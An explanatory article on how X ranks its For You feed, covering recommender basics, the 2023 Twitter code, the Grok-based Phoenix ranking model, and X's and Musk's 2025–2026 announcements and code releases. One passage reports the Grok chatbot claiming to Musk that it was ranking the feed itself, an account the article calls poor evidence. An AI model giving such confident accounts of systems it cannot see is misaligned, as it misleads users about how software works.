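# How X uses Grok to rank users' feeds

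## How a social media feed is ranked

X, called Twitter until July 2023, is a social network where people publish short posts, pictures and videos. The app opens on the For You feed, a list of posts that software called a recommender system chooses and orders for each user. The list includes posts from accounts the user does not follow. In March 2026 X announced that it was bringing Grok, an AI model, into its recommender system, and press reports said this would replace the feed's reliance on "engagement metrics". Whether that is true depends on how feeds work and on what the reports meant by "engagement metrics", which can refer to several things.

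X and Grok belong to the same company. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and a year later his AI company, xAI, launched the Grok chatbot on the network. xAI acquired X in March 2025 in an all-stock deal worth $33 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI, and with it X and Grok (Tamsut, 2026, *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*). SpaceX has since gone public, and its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to September 30 lists its shares on Nasdaq. SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in May ahead of the share sale, states that Musk would be able to decide any matter that needs shareholder approval. Statements about the feed from X, xAI and Musk therefore all come from one business under one man's control. That business has an interest in engagement, meaning what users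 do with posts. Social Media Today quoted SpaceX's plan, from the same filing, to "drive X revenue growth by increasing engagement across our users".

### From millions of posts to one feed

X's users write about 350 million posts a day, according to SpaceX. A feed limited to followed accounts is smaller, but people still miss posts in it. Instagram reported that its users in 2016 saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. Platforms therefore need a rule for which posts to show first, and the simplest is to start with the newest. Until 2016, Twitter roughly followed this rule, showing users what the accounts they followed had written or reposted. Since then, software has ordered the feed by estimating what each user will respond to.

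*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), written by Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the usual procedure. Running a careful calculation on every available post would take far too long, so the system first searches for a few hundred or a few thousand posts that might suit the user, called candidates. On X, some candidates are in-network, from accounts the user follows, and the rest are out-of-network, from accounts the user does not follow. This search can be approximate because a slower, more accurate model then ranks the candidates.

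That model estimates how likely the user is to like each candidate, reply to it, repost it and so on. In Narayanan's summary, most systems do this by looking at how similar users engaged with similar posts. Users count as similar mainly when they have reacted to the same things. Age, gender and location help with a newcomer but lose their importance once the newcomer has a history of actions. Posts count as similar when they share a subject or when the same people have reacted to them. Hardly anyone has reacted to a post that went up a minute ago, so the system has to rely on its content. As reactions accumulate, they become the main evidence.

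The system then has several probabilities for each candidate and needs a single number to sort by. The standard solution is a weighted sum:

Score = Σ (ranking weight × predicted probability of the action)

A ranking weight is a number that represents how much the company values a user's action. Likes and replies get positive weights, while blocking the author or reporting the post gets a negative weight. A post that seems likely to annoy the user therefore ranks lower.

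Filters remove posts the user should not see. According to the guide that X (2026) published with its code, X's system saves work by dropping duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted before it scores the rest. After scoring, it removes posts that are deleted, spam or violent. When it assembles the feed, it typically lowers the scores of repeated authors so that one favorite doesn't fill the screen, and it adds advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow.

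Ranking systems predict reactions such as likes and replies because these arrive within seconds and each concerns a single post. A company presumably wants satisfied users who keep coming back for years, but no one can measure how much one post contributes to that. Engagement is a stand-in for the things the company cares about, and the choice of stand-in matters. For example, YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click until 2012, which filled the site with misleading thumbnails, and then switched to expected watch time.

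The predictions are also much weaker than commonly believed. Narayanan wrote that on most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The method still works because a feed only needs to order posts somewhat better than chance, across an enormous number of posts.

Other platforms also rank feeds this way. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* (2026) describes several machine-learning models that together select and rank what a Facebook user sees. In 2018, Facebook was already adding up weighted probabilities that a user would like, comment on or share a post.

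### The system Twitter published in 2023

On March 31, 2023, five months after Musk's purchase, Twitter released much of its recommendation code along with a blog post explaining it. The system consisted of separate services built up over more than a decade. One of them, Home Mixer, assembled the feed by calling the others. For each request, it gathered about 1,500 candidate posts from hundreds of millions. On average, half the posts in the finished feed were from accounts the user followed (in-network) and half were from other accounts (out-of-network). A model named Real Graph estimated how likely any two users were to interact, and the more likely a user was to interact with an author, the more of that author's posts became candidates. Other services found out-of-network posts by following chains of likes and follows from one account to the next. Another, SimClusters, sorted users into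 about 145,000 communities, which it updated every three weeks, and represented each post by its current popularity in each community.

All the candidates then went to a ranker, a neural network with about 48 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), far fewer than a modern language model has. The ranker used thousands of features that engineers had designed by hand. Each feature was a single piece of information about the post, its author or the reader, such as whether the author had a verified account. The ranker used them to estimate the probability of each of ten possible reactions, and these probabilities determined the post's score. Hand-written rules then adjusted the score. One rule multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, though Narayanan warned in a second piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute that this did not mean two to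 four times as many readers. The whole process took under 1.5 seconds and ran about five billion times a day.

Narayanan concluded that Twitter had "a standard engagement prediction algorithm", much like its competitors'. He also pointed out that Twitter had withheld the trained models and the data behind them, and had published the ranking weights separately from the main code. X has since replaced this design, though it lasted in some form into 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the version that X updated that year and found roughly 615,000 lines of code spread over dozens of services, with Grok added at several points. In January 2026 X published a different codebase. The company said that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature", as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported, and that a single model based on Grok now did most of the ranking.

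### Three meanings of "engagement metrics"

People usually use "engagement metrics" to mean the public counts under a post, such as 40,000 likes or 900 replies. These counts are the same for every viewer, so a feed that ranked posts by them alone would show everyone the same popular posts.

A user's action history is the record of what that person has liked, replied to, shared, watched or skipped, and most of it is visible only to the company. Narayanan calculated that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves behind a record of more than half a million videos. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he describes this record as the fuel of the recommendation engine.

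Predicted engagement is the model's estimate of what a given user will do with a given post, so it differs from user to user. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, repeats the point that each term in the 2023 formula stood for the probability that the user would take an action, not the number of people who already had.

Suppose a post about sourdough has 40,000 likes. Anna has liked baking posts for months, and Ben scrolls past anything to do with food. The public count is 40,000 for both of them. Their action histories have little in common, so the model might put the chance of a like at 6% for Anna and 0.1% for Ben. A post from a village bakery with twelve likes could well come out above the famous one in Anna's feed. (The figures are invented, but this is how the calculation runs.)

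The 2023 system used engagement in three ways: SimClusters drew on the likes a post had already collected, Real Graph and the ranker learned from users' past behavior, and the score came from predicted engagement. A company can drop one of these and keep the others. For example, it could ignore public counts and still rank every post by how likely the user is to react to it. The order would then still depend on engagement, though no longer on like counts.

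In the current version of its code, dated May 15, 2026, X describes a model that predicts engagement from the user's action history, and a final score that is a weighted combination of those predictions. The code also lists public counts among the data the system can fetch for each post. To stop ranking by engagement, X would have to base the score on something other than expected reactions, such as a judgment of whether a post is accurate or well written. Many readers of the March headlines probably imagined Grok making that kind of judgment.

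### Transformers, language models and Grok

The name "Grok" refers to more than one piece of software. Most people know it as the chatbot on X. The chatbot runs on a large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text until it can read and write. Nearly all such models use a neural network design called the transformer.

A transformer turns each item in a sequence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In every layer, a step called attention calculates how much each item should count in interpreting each of the others, and blends their numbers accordingly. In "the bank raised its interest rate", attention uses "interest rate" to shift the numbers for "bank" toward the financial meaning. A last step converts the result into predictions. In a language model, the items are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts which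 piece comes next. Training repeats this many times, adjusting the model's parameters after each prediction to make the right answer a little more probable. To write a reply, the chatbot predicts one piece, adds it to the text and repeats.

A transformer can also process a sequence of a user's actions instead of words, such as liking one post, replying to another and stopping to watch a video. If a candidate post is added to the end of the sequence, the transformer can learn to predict whether the user will like it, much as it learns to predict which word follows a phrase. The order of the actions can carry information, as word order does in a sentence, and an engineer doesn't have to decide in advance which patterns are important.

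In its notes on the code for Phoenix, its current ranking system, X (2026) states that the core architecture comes from Grok-1, a language model that xAI released to the public in 2024, and that engineers adapted it for recommendation with new kinds of input. An architecture fixes how many layers a model has, what each one computes and how they connect, but what the model can do depends on its parameters, which come from training. A model with this architecture can hold a conversation if it is trained on text. The ranking model is trained on likes and replies instead, so it produces the probabilities that someone will like, reply to or block a post. It cannot write a sentence or answer a question about whether a post is true. xAI's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, now labeled SpaceXAI, keeps the feed algorithm, the Grok-1 release and the chatbot's instructions in three separate repositories.

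However, another part of the system does use Grok to process the text of posts. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 code already used a Grok language model to annotate posts and help with moderation, for example by flagging spam. These labels can remove a post from the feed or change its chances of being shown, so they influence the feed differently from a prediction of who will press "like".

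## What X and Musk announced

Statements from X and Musk are better evidence of what the company intended, or at least wanted people to expect, than of what the software did. X and Musk seldom made clear whether "Grok" meant the ranking model built on Grok's architecture or a language model that reads posts. But many of the statements included a deadline, so readers can check them against what happened next.

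### The March 2026 announcement

On the evening of March 19, 2026, Musk posted that X would roll out a major update to its recommendation algorithm the following week and publish the code when the update went live. Basenor, a shop that sells Tesla accessories, reported the post in *X Recommendation Algorithm Gets Major Update* (2026) and rated its confidence in the news as high.

Nikita Bier, who had joined X as head of product in mid-2025, wrote, "The full power of Grok on the algorithm launches next week," and called the update "the most important change we've done on X". The Technology Express' *X to Roll Out Grok AI Recommendation Algorithm Next Week* quoted his post but gave its date only as Thursday. That was probably March 26, because *Elon Musk's X to Integrate Grok AI into Core Recommendation Algorithm* (Smith, 2026) reported that day that The Economic Times and Indiatimes expected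 the change as early as the following week. If so, the launch had slipped by a week since Musk's post.

Bier's two sentences do not mention engagement, and Basenor's account of Musk's post does not say that X would stop using it to rank posts. Basenor wrote that the model would rank posts by predicted engagement.

The idea that Grok would replace engagement metrics seems to have come from the press. The Technology Express wrote that X was "formally moving away from traditional engagement-based ranking signals" and would "rely entirely on AI-driven content analysis". It cited no one at X for this and presented it as a consequence of what Bier had posted. Smith's article, which its publisher labels as AI-generated, also described a move beyond engagement-based ranking, but said that the Indian reports gave no specific technical details. In a second article the next day, based on ET BrandEquity's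 version of the story, Smith wrote more cautiously that X was "potentially" moving beyond likes and retweets.

The Technology Express article also includes evidence against its own claim. Further down, it cites documentation X published in January, which describes a Grok-based transformer that learns what is relevant from user engagement.

Speed and cost are also reasons to doubt that a chatbot-style model would rank everyone's feed directly. Smith pointed out that ranking has to happen in milliseconds and that running a large language model on every ranking decision would be extremely expensive. At the volume of the 2023 system (five billion runs a day with 1,500 candidates each), the model would have to evaluate roughly 7.5 trillion pairs of a user and a post every day. Processing 100 million new posts once each would take about 75,000 times fewer evaluations. A company could plausibly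 do that and store the results, which is close to Smith's suggestion that X might use Grok in the background to produce additional signals.

### What Musk had promised in 2025

Musk wanted Grok to run the feed at least several months before March 2026. In 2025, after xAI bought X, The Information reported layoffs in an X engineering team that dealt with trust and safety issues. The team had already shrunk from more than 100 people before Musk's takeover to fewer than 20. The Information linked the cuts to Musk's desire to replace as much of X's engineering as possible with Grok, including the recommendation algorithm and the system that targets advertisements. He had put two xAI engineers, the twin brothers Dima and Ievgin Soboliev, in charge of the transition. The details of the cuts came from unnamed people with direct knowledge of them, not from the company's publicity.

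Musk set the first public deadline in September 2025. According to Social Media Today, he said the algorithm would be purely AI by November and that X would make its code public about every two weeks. Also in September, Bier said the aim was for users to escape "the mainstream algo and the political crusades" and find a niche where friendly people would respond to their posts. He wrote that anyone still seeing videos of fights at gas stations had an account that was "not ramped up yet", meaning the system had not yet seen enough of that person's behavior. Social Media Today described the whole effort as a way to keep people engaged and coming back every day, and at this stage nobody was presenting AI as an alternative to pursuing engagement.

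Musk became more specific on October 17. The Hans India's *Elon Musk says X to scrap heuristic* quoted him as "aiming for deletion of all heuristics within 4 to 6 weeks", or between November 14 and 28. A heuristic here is a rule that engineers write by hand, like the one that multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts in 2023. Instead, Grok would "literally read every post and watch every video", more than 100 million a day, and match them to the people likely to be interested. Musk said this would help with the problem new and small accounts have, "where you post something great, but nobody sees it". Social Media Today reported that he also said users would be able to adjust their feeds, temporarily or permanently, by asking Grok.

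This promise comes closest to what the March headlines described. A model that reads a new post can judge its subject and quality before anyone has reacted to it, which would help an author with no followers. The Technology Express repeated the October promise just after its claim about engagement, and may have thought the March update fulfilled it. But Musk was describing how the system would learn what a post contains. The system would still need a way to decide which posts to show each person first, and predicted engagement can serve that purpose as well as anything else.

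X met some of these commitments late and some only in part. The documentation that X released in January 2026 states that the company had removed "most heuristics", where Musk had promised to delete all of them. The version of May 2026 still contains a rule that lowers the scores of repeated authors and another that adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. Both are heuristics, if fairly ordinary ones. (Removing every such rule might not even be desirable, since a model that scores each post separately cannot notice that it is about to show five posts by the same person.)

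It is harder to check whether Grok reads every post. SpaceX reported about 350 million posts a day in its share-sale filing, more than three times Musk's figure. The two may have counted differently, for example if SpaceX included replies and Musk did not. If they counted the same way, a model that reads a little over 100 million posts a day would miss most of them.

Social Media Today raised a different limitation in October, that people could avoid the recommendation algorithm by setting their default to the Following feed, which contains only posts from accounts they have chosen. In November 2025, four months before the March announcement, Musk extended Grok to that feed. "Posts of people you follow are now ranked by Grok!" he wrote, adding that users could still choose an unfiltered chronological order. NDTV reported that the feed would now sort posts by engagement and relevance.

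The Grok chatbot replied to Musk's post that it was ranking the feed itself and putting the most engaging posts first, based on its prediction of what the user would like. The reply is poor evidence of how the feed worked, because a chatbot can produce a fluent account of software it has no access to. It does show how easily the two meanings of Grok are confused, even in the output of X's own product.

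### What was new in March

On January 10, 2026, Musk promised to publish the code for the new algorithm within seven days and to repeat this every four weeks, with developer notes on what had changed. X published the code on January 20, three days late, as PPC Land reported. In that code, the Grok-based transformer already did the ranking.

This makes it unclear what changed in March. The Technology Express described a "new system" codenamed Phoenix, with a transformer architecture and end-to-end learning, in which a single model learns the task from data without engineers designing the intermediate steps. All of this was already in the January code. Neither Bier nor Musk, as quoted in these reports, explained how the "full power" of Grok differed from what X had announced two months earlier.

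X's next set of update notes, dated May 15, lists seven groups of changes, none of which replaces predicted engagement as the basis of the score. Two of the additions might fit Bier's description. One is Grox, a service that classifies posts by topic and checks them for spam and violations of X's rules. X called it new to the release, although an earlier version of the feed had also used a Grok language model to label posts. The other is a source of candidate posts called "Phoenix MoE". MoE usually stands for "mixture of experts", a large model design in which only some parts run on each input. Bier might have been referring to a larger version of the ranking model, more extensive labeling of posts, or both. He might also have been using "full power" loosely.

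The notes describe what X added to the public code, which may differ from what it turned on for users in late March or early April. The update could have launched on time but not appeared in the public code until May. But the scoring formula X published in May was still based on predicted reactions, which suggests that the March update had not ended X's reliance on engagement.

### The promise to publish code every four weeks

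X missed its own four-week release schedule for most of 2026. Counting from January 20, releases would have been due on February 17, March 17, April 14, May 12, June 9, July 7 and August 4. X's next two major releases came on May 15 and August 13, after gaps of about 16 and 13 weeks. X had already missed two dates when Basenor told its readers in March to expect an update every four weeks.

The code that Musk promised for the day of the March launch does not seem to have appeared then either. Bessi (2026), who reviewed the January code in *xAI*, a newsletter series on the recommendation system, described the May 15 release as coming four months later. Basenor had argued that publishing the code and launching the update together would show outsiders that the public code was the code in use. Without a release in March, outsiders had nothing to compare with the feed when the announcement was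 attracting the most attention.

Bessi counted 187 changed files and more than 18,000 added lines in the May release. He described the January code as readable but impossible to run because it lacked a trained model, whereas the May version included a small one.

In July, Musk made a much larger promise. *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes him as saying that X would "make the entire codebase of X open source, with no exceptions" after a review for security vulnerabilities. Musk also said that X would invite outside reviewers to confirm that the published code was the code X was running. Hutchinson compared the announcement to *Groundhog Day*. In 2023, Musk had promised regular updates to the code Twitter published that spring, and Hutchinson wrote that none had ever come. X did update that code in 2025, but one update in more than two years falls far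 short of regular updates.

The August 13 release went further than the earlier ones. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quoted a TechCrunch report that the public codebase had grown 10 to 15 times larger and now included the weights X gives different signals. Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, told TechCrunch that people would be "fairly shocked" by the release. He also said that outsiders could run parts of the system themselves, including the ranker. X said its engineers would consider changes that the public proposed.

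This was still less than the entire codebase, and the report that Slashdot quoted mentions no outside reviewers. Several Slashdot readers objected that nobody outside X could tell whether the site was using the published code. One expected the general structure to be accurate but doubted that X would reveal every "lever" it could pull on the live system.

X then began releasing code much more often. By early December 2026, Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of the AI model Claude, was comparing each week's code with the previous week's. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread he posted that month, followed changes to a single ranking weight through late September, mid-October, early November and December. He counted 211 files and about 15,000 new lines in the latest release, making it similar in size to the May release, which had taken X four months to publish. X was now publishing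 code more often than it had promised, but the code was incomplete. Mick found that a switch controlling one of the new ranking rules was missing from the public version. He guessed that the rule was active but could not confirm it.

### Changes to the feed from July to October 2026

On July 13, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* that X was changing the algorithm to favor "mutuals", Bier's term for people who follow each other. Bier called the change a small tweak. "We noticed this data was missing from the algo," he wrote, and said this "made your friends appear less in your replies". He said the reply section had come to feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize". He hoped the change would also help groups form around shared interests, which he said many users had asked for.

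Reports differed on what the change would do. Hutchinson wrote that it would show people more posts from the profiles they follow. The next day Moon (2026), in *X's Algorithm Will Finally Prioritize Replies From People You Already Follow*, described a boost for a user's replies in the comment sections of friends. Bier himself described a change to how visible a user's posts are to mutuals, meaning accounts that follow each other, and used replies as his example. The change was therefore narrower than a boost for every followed account, since many people follow celebrities and news outlets that do not follow them back.

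X had justified dropping hand-engineered features by saying that the transformer would learn what was relevant from people's behavior. A model can in principle infer who someone's friends are this way, because people tend to like and reply to their friends' posts. But according to Bier, the feed had been showing people too little from their friends, and X's engineers had to supply the missing information. Hutchinson thought it odd that a social network needed to add a rule to show people the accounts they had chosen to follow. He saw this as typical of feeds that rely more on what users do than on whom they follow.

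X's notes of May 15 list "mutual follow graphs" and "mutual follow scores" among the data that the system could fetch. Two months later, however, Bier said that data about mutuals was missing. Both statements could be true. The system might have fetched the data without using it in the score, or X might have used it in the main feed but not in ordering replies. The code X published in May might also have been newer than the code it was running. In any of these cases, the presence of data in the public code would not prove that it affected anyone's feed.

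Musk announced two more changes in October: a better prediction of how long a user would spend viewing a post, and a way to identify posts that people read from beginning to end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported them on October 20. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), published a day later, reported that they involved both the models that find candidate posts and the models that rank them.

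Musk was proposing to measure one kind of engagement, time spent on a post, more precisely than the system already did. The code X published in May predicted "dwell", meaning that a user stops on a post, as well as video views. YouTube made a similar change when it switched from clicks to watch time. As in March, though, the coverage described a move away from engagement. Tom's Guide contrasted the changes with a reliance on "familiar engagement signals such as likes, reposts and replies", and the headline in International Business Times UK said that X would focus on reading time "instead of just retweets and likes".

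The change could still make a real difference to what people see. Many people read posts without ever pressing "like", so a feed that relies on likes has little information about their interests. Counting reading time would give them more influence over their own feeds. But reading time is an ambiguous signal, because people also linger over posts that confuse or anger them.

Neither article established that the changes had taken effect. Tom's Guide's headline said that Musk had "just changed" the algorithm, while International Business Times UK described models still in development and noted that X had not explained how it would roll them out. X had also not said how much the new predictions would count relative to existing signals. This matters because reading time and finishing a post can favor different posts. Someone may spend three minutes on a long essay without finishing it, while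 almost everyone who stops at a one-line joke reads it to the end.

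## How the Grok-based ranking model works

X's announcements left unclear what the Grok-based ranking model receives and produces, but the published code is much more specific. X's notes on the May 15, 2026 version describe the path of a For You feed request from start to finish, and outside readers have since added detail from the larger August version.

### Collecting candidates

Suppose Anna, the user who likes baking posts, opens the For You feed. Her app sends a request to Home Mixer, the service that builds feeds by calling other services. Home Mixer first collects information about Anna, including, according to X, her recent engagement history and the accounts she follows. The May version also fetches the topics she follows, her IP address, her mutual follows, the posts X has recently sent her and a Bloom filter of the posts she has already seen. A Bloom filter is a record that uses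 very little memory but occasionally gives a false match, so Home Mixer may drop a post that Anna has never seen.

Home Mixer then calls several sources of candidates at the same time. One of them, Thunder, supplies the in-network posts. It keeps recent posts from all users in memory, sorted by author, and updates them as people publish and delete. According to codepointer's code walkthrough, *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, Thunder covers the last 48 hours. This step needs no AI. Thunder looks up the accounts Anna follows and returns their recent posts in under a millisecond.

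Out-of-network posts are harder to find, because nearly every recent post on X could qualify. Bekavac and Mayer counted about 35 sources for them in the 2025 code. X's description of the new system named only one, Phoenix's retrieval model. In May X added separate sources for topics and for "Phoenix MoE". Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for a Russian technology site, that by August the public code also included SimClusters, which Twitter used in 2023 to sort users into communities. X may have brought SimClusters back, or may have used it all along and only published it in August.

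JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author used AI to read the August code, puts the combined pool at a few thousand candidates. Home Mixer fetches more data on each candidate, such as its text and media, its author's name and verification status, and the length of any video.

Ten filters then run one after another, according to the May notes. They remove old, duplicate and already seen posts, Anna's own posts, repeated reposts of the same content, paywalled posts she hasn't paid for, and posts containing words she has muted. Phoenix's ranking model scores the remaining posts.

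### How Phoenix finds posts from unfollowed accounts

Phoenix consists of two models, one for retrieval and one for ranking. The retrieval model has to search millions of posts, so each comparison must take very little computation. X uses a common design called a two-tower model, in which two neural networks, the towers, each produce a vector (a list of numbers) of the same length. The user tower is a transformer that turns Anna's engagement history into one vector. The candidate tower turns each post into one vector. *01 System Overview*, the first in a series of lecture notes on the January code, describes the candidate tower as a simpler kind of network. The system computes the post vectors in advance.

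To compare Anna with a post, Phoenix calculates the dot product of their vectors. It multiplies each number in one vector by the number in the same position in the other, then adds up the results. Because Phoenix first scales every vector to a length of 1, the dot product falls between −1 and 1. A higher value means the vectors point in more similar directions.

The vectors in X's published model have more than a hundred numbers, but two are enough for an example. Say Anna's vector is (0.96, 0.28):

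| Post | Vector | Dot product with Anna's vector |
|---|---|---|
| A village bakery's new loaf | (1, 0) | 0.96 × 1 + 0.28 × 0 = 0.96 |
| The pies at a football ground | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 × 0.6 + 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.80 |
| A football match report | (0, 1) | 0.96 × 0 + 0.28 × 1 = 0.28 |

If Phoenix retrieved only two posts, they would be the loaf and the pies. In this invented example, the first number seems to stand for baking and the second for football, but nobody assigns such meanings in the real system. Training adjusts the vectors until users are close to the posts they tend to engage with.

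A post's vector doesn't depend on who is reading, so the system can compute it once and use it for everyone. To handle Anna's request, the system then only has to run the user tower once and search for the nearest post vectors. The search is approximate, meaning it skips most posts and may miss some good matches.

The disadvantage is that the towers work separately, so the model has to score the match between Anna and a post with a single dot product. Unlike the slower ranking model, it cannot compare the post with each thing she did last week.

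### What the ranking model receives

The ranking model processes a sequence of vectors: one for Anna, one for each of her recent interactions, and one for each candidate. The miniature version that X published in May takes up to 127 past interactions and 64 candidates at a time.

*Hash-based Embeddings*, part of an independent guide that quotes the code from early 2026, lists the model's inputs:

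- For Anna, the model receives her user ID in a hashed form.
- For each past interaction, it receives the hashed IDs of the post and its author, what Anna did, and the "product surface", meaning the part of the app where she saw the post.
- For each candidate, it receives the hashed IDs of the post and its author, and the product surface. What Anna will do is missing, since that is what the model has to predict.

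An ID is only a serial number, so the model has to look up a vector for it in a table. Giving every user their own row would take too much memory. By the guide's calculation, a billion users with 256 numbers each would need about a terabyte, and posts would need even more. Phoenix instead uses fixed-size tables, which have a million rows each in the published model. It converts each ID into a row number with a hash function, a formula that always gives the same result for the same ID.

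However, IDs have to share rows. With a billion users and a million rows, about 1,000 users would share each row, so it would contain little information about any one of them. Phoenix therefore uses two hash functions, which assign each user two rows. In the guide's example, user 123456789 gets rows 42,857 and 91,234. Many other users share one of those rows, but very few share both, because a million rows allow a trillion pairs. The model joins the vectors from the two rows end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix of learned numbers, which produces one vector of the usual length.

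Posts and authors go through the same process. In the guide's example, one of the user's past likes becomes 1,536 numbers: 512 for the post, 512 for its author, 256 for the action and 256 for the product surface. Another learned matrix reduces these to the 256 numbers that enter the transformer.

### Does the ranking model read posts?

The published ranking model takes only identifiers and a record of past behavior as input, not the words, images or video in posts. *x-algo*, a teardown of the May code, concludes that the ranker "never reads your post". The demonstration that X published in May is even better evidence. It ranks sports posts for an imaginary user without using their text. According to X's list of its contents, the demonstration package holds only post IDs, vectors, model parameters, settings and a short action history.

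The model that X runs could in theory differ from the public code, but in both January and May X described that code as "representative of the model used internally with the exception of specific scaling optimizations". Adding the text of posts would be a much bigger difference than scaling optimizations. Home Mixer does fetch each post's text before ranking, because it needs the text for tasks such as checking for muted words. Grok language models also read posts, but in a separate part of the system.

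The model can still rank posts because training adjusts a post's numbers as people react to it. This method, called collaborative filtering, is much older than language models. X trains the production version of Phoenix continuously on new engagement, so a post's numbers can presumably change while it is still circulating.

This makes brand-new posts hard to rank. *Hash-based Embeddings* lists it as a benefit that every new ID gets a vector immediately, but that vector comes from rows shaped by older, unrelated posts. Until people react to a post, the author's vector is the most useful information the model has. That should help authors who already get reactions from people like Anna, but it does nothing for a newcomer with a great first post. In October 2025, Musk said that Grok would solve this problem by reading everything. JOPR found a simpler solution in the August code, a rule that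 can lift one little-seen post from a small account to around the 15th or 16th place in a feed.

The inputs also leave out public engagement counts. codepointer claims that Phoenix receives different engagement features if a post has 100 likes when one user sees it and 500 when another does, but the published list of inputs has no such features. A post's popularity can still affect the predictions indirectly, because the model learns partly from people's likes.

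### Why candidates cannot affect each other's scores

In an ordinary transformer, the numbers for one item in a sequence can depend on the other items. This is useful in a sentence but awkward in a list of candidates, because the score of the bakery's post could change depending on which posts happened to be next to it. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026), a paper on recommendation with language models, expresses the problem as a formula. With ordinary attention, *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) writes, the score of candidate *i* is

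s_i = f(H, c_i, c_<i, p_i)

where H is the user's history, c_i is the candidate, c_<i stands for the candidates listed before it, and p_i is its position. Shuffling the list can therefore change the scores. A better formula would be s_i = g(H, c_i), in which only the user's history and the post itself matter.

Phoenix prevents candidates from influencing each other by using an attention mask, a grid of ones and zeros that controls which items can use information from which others. *Candidate Isolation*, another part of the independent guide, quotes the function that builds it. The function sets all the entries between candidates to zero and then restores the diagonal, so that each candidate can still use its own vector. With two past actions and three candidates, the candidates' rows look like this:

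| | Anna | Past action 1 | Past action 2 | Post A | Post B | Post C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A can use | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Post B can use | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Post C can use | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The code includes a test that fails if any candidate can attend to another. X's diagram differs slightly from the code. It shows that all of Anna's past actions can draw on one another, but in the code each can draw only on earlier ones. X's notes are therefore better read as a summary of the code than as an exact specification.

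The formula also depends on the candidate's position in the list, and a mask does not remove this source of variation. *DuoLM* (2026) describes a different recommender that uses the same kind of mask and numbers every candidate as if it came directly after the user's history. X's notes do not mention how Phoenix numbers candidates. If it numbers them consecutively, as is usual, a post's score could still vary a little with its place in the batch.

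Isolating candidates also saves computation, because a model can process the shared history once per request and reuse the result for every candidate. *DuoLM* does this, and Phoenix's layout of one history followed by many candidates allows it too.

Isolation also makes it safe to store scores and reuse them. JOPR found that in the August code, Home Mixer stores up to 750 positively scored candidates for 180 seconds. If Anna refreshes within that time and at least 500 of them are available, Home Mixer skips the usual retrieval and ranking and builds the next feed from the stored scores, which is why a refreshed feed can look so much like the last one. The scores are useful only for Anna, and they go out of date as her history changes. If she likes five football posts in those three minutes, her next feed may not reflect it.

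In return, X gave up a chance for the model to learn variety. If candidate posts could attend to each other, the model might learn that a fourth sports post in a row is less welcome than the first. *The mask in the README*, an essay on this design choice, points out that X now has to use hand-coded rules to vary the feed.

### From predictions to a finished feed

For each candidate, the ranking model outputs a separate prediction for every reaction it covers. The January model predicted 18 probabilities and the time the user would spend on the post, making 19 predictions in all. JOPR counted about sixty in August. Phoenix's probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because Anna can like a post, reply to it and follow its author, whereas a language model's probabilities for the next word must, since only one word can come next.

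Home Mixer combines the predictions into a weighted score, applies several adjustments and sorts the posts. In the August code, it selects 50 posts but shows only 35. It selects the extra 15 because the final checks, which look for deleted posts, spam and violence, run after the selection and usually remove some. Another check keeps only the highest-scoring branch of any conversation. The system also drops a reply if it cannot load the post that the reply answers.

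The order can still change after ranking. According to JOPR, the code that places ads separates posts that are safe for brands to appear beside from those that are not, and it may rearrange them so that each ad has suitable neighbors. The position of a post in Anna's feed therefore depends partly on advertisers' requirements, not only on her predicted reactions. X also puts its own prompts at the top of the feed and suggestions of accounts to follow in the sixth slot.

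### What X released in January, May and August

Each of X's three major releases in 2026 contained a more complete version of Phoenix:

| Release | Code for Phoenix | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| January 20 | Example code, with separate programs for retrieval and ranking | None |
| May 15 | One program that runs retrieval and then ranking | A miniature model with a sample of sports posts |
| August 13 | Code for training and serving the production model, with synthetic data and small test configurations | X withheld the production model's trained weights |

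The miniature model in the May release is a snapshot taken during training on the same kind of live engagement data as the production model. It comes with about 537,000 sports posts from a six-hour period and a sample history for an imaginary user, who liked and lingered on three posts, one each about the NFL, the NBA and the NHL. The program retrieves the 200 posts that best match this history and prints the probability of several reactions to each. Anyone can edit the history and see how the ranking changes.

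X gives two different descriptions of this model. Both include 4 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step), but the list of updates gives 256-number vectors and 2 layers, while the separate notes on Phoenix give 128-number vectors and 4 layers. The file sizes fit the second description better. Each of the two models has tables for users, posts and authors, with a million rows per table. At 128 four-byte numbers per row, the tables would take up about 1.5 GB, close to the 1.4 GB that X lists. At 256 numbers per row, they would take up twice as much, unless X stored them at lower precision.

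These tables account for nearly all of the roughly 3 GB download. The rest of the ranking model, including its transformer, takes up only 3 MB. That is about 750,000 parameters at four bytes each, compared with 48 million in the ranker Twitter described in 2023. Most of what the miniature model has learned is therefore in the vectors for individual users, posts and authors.

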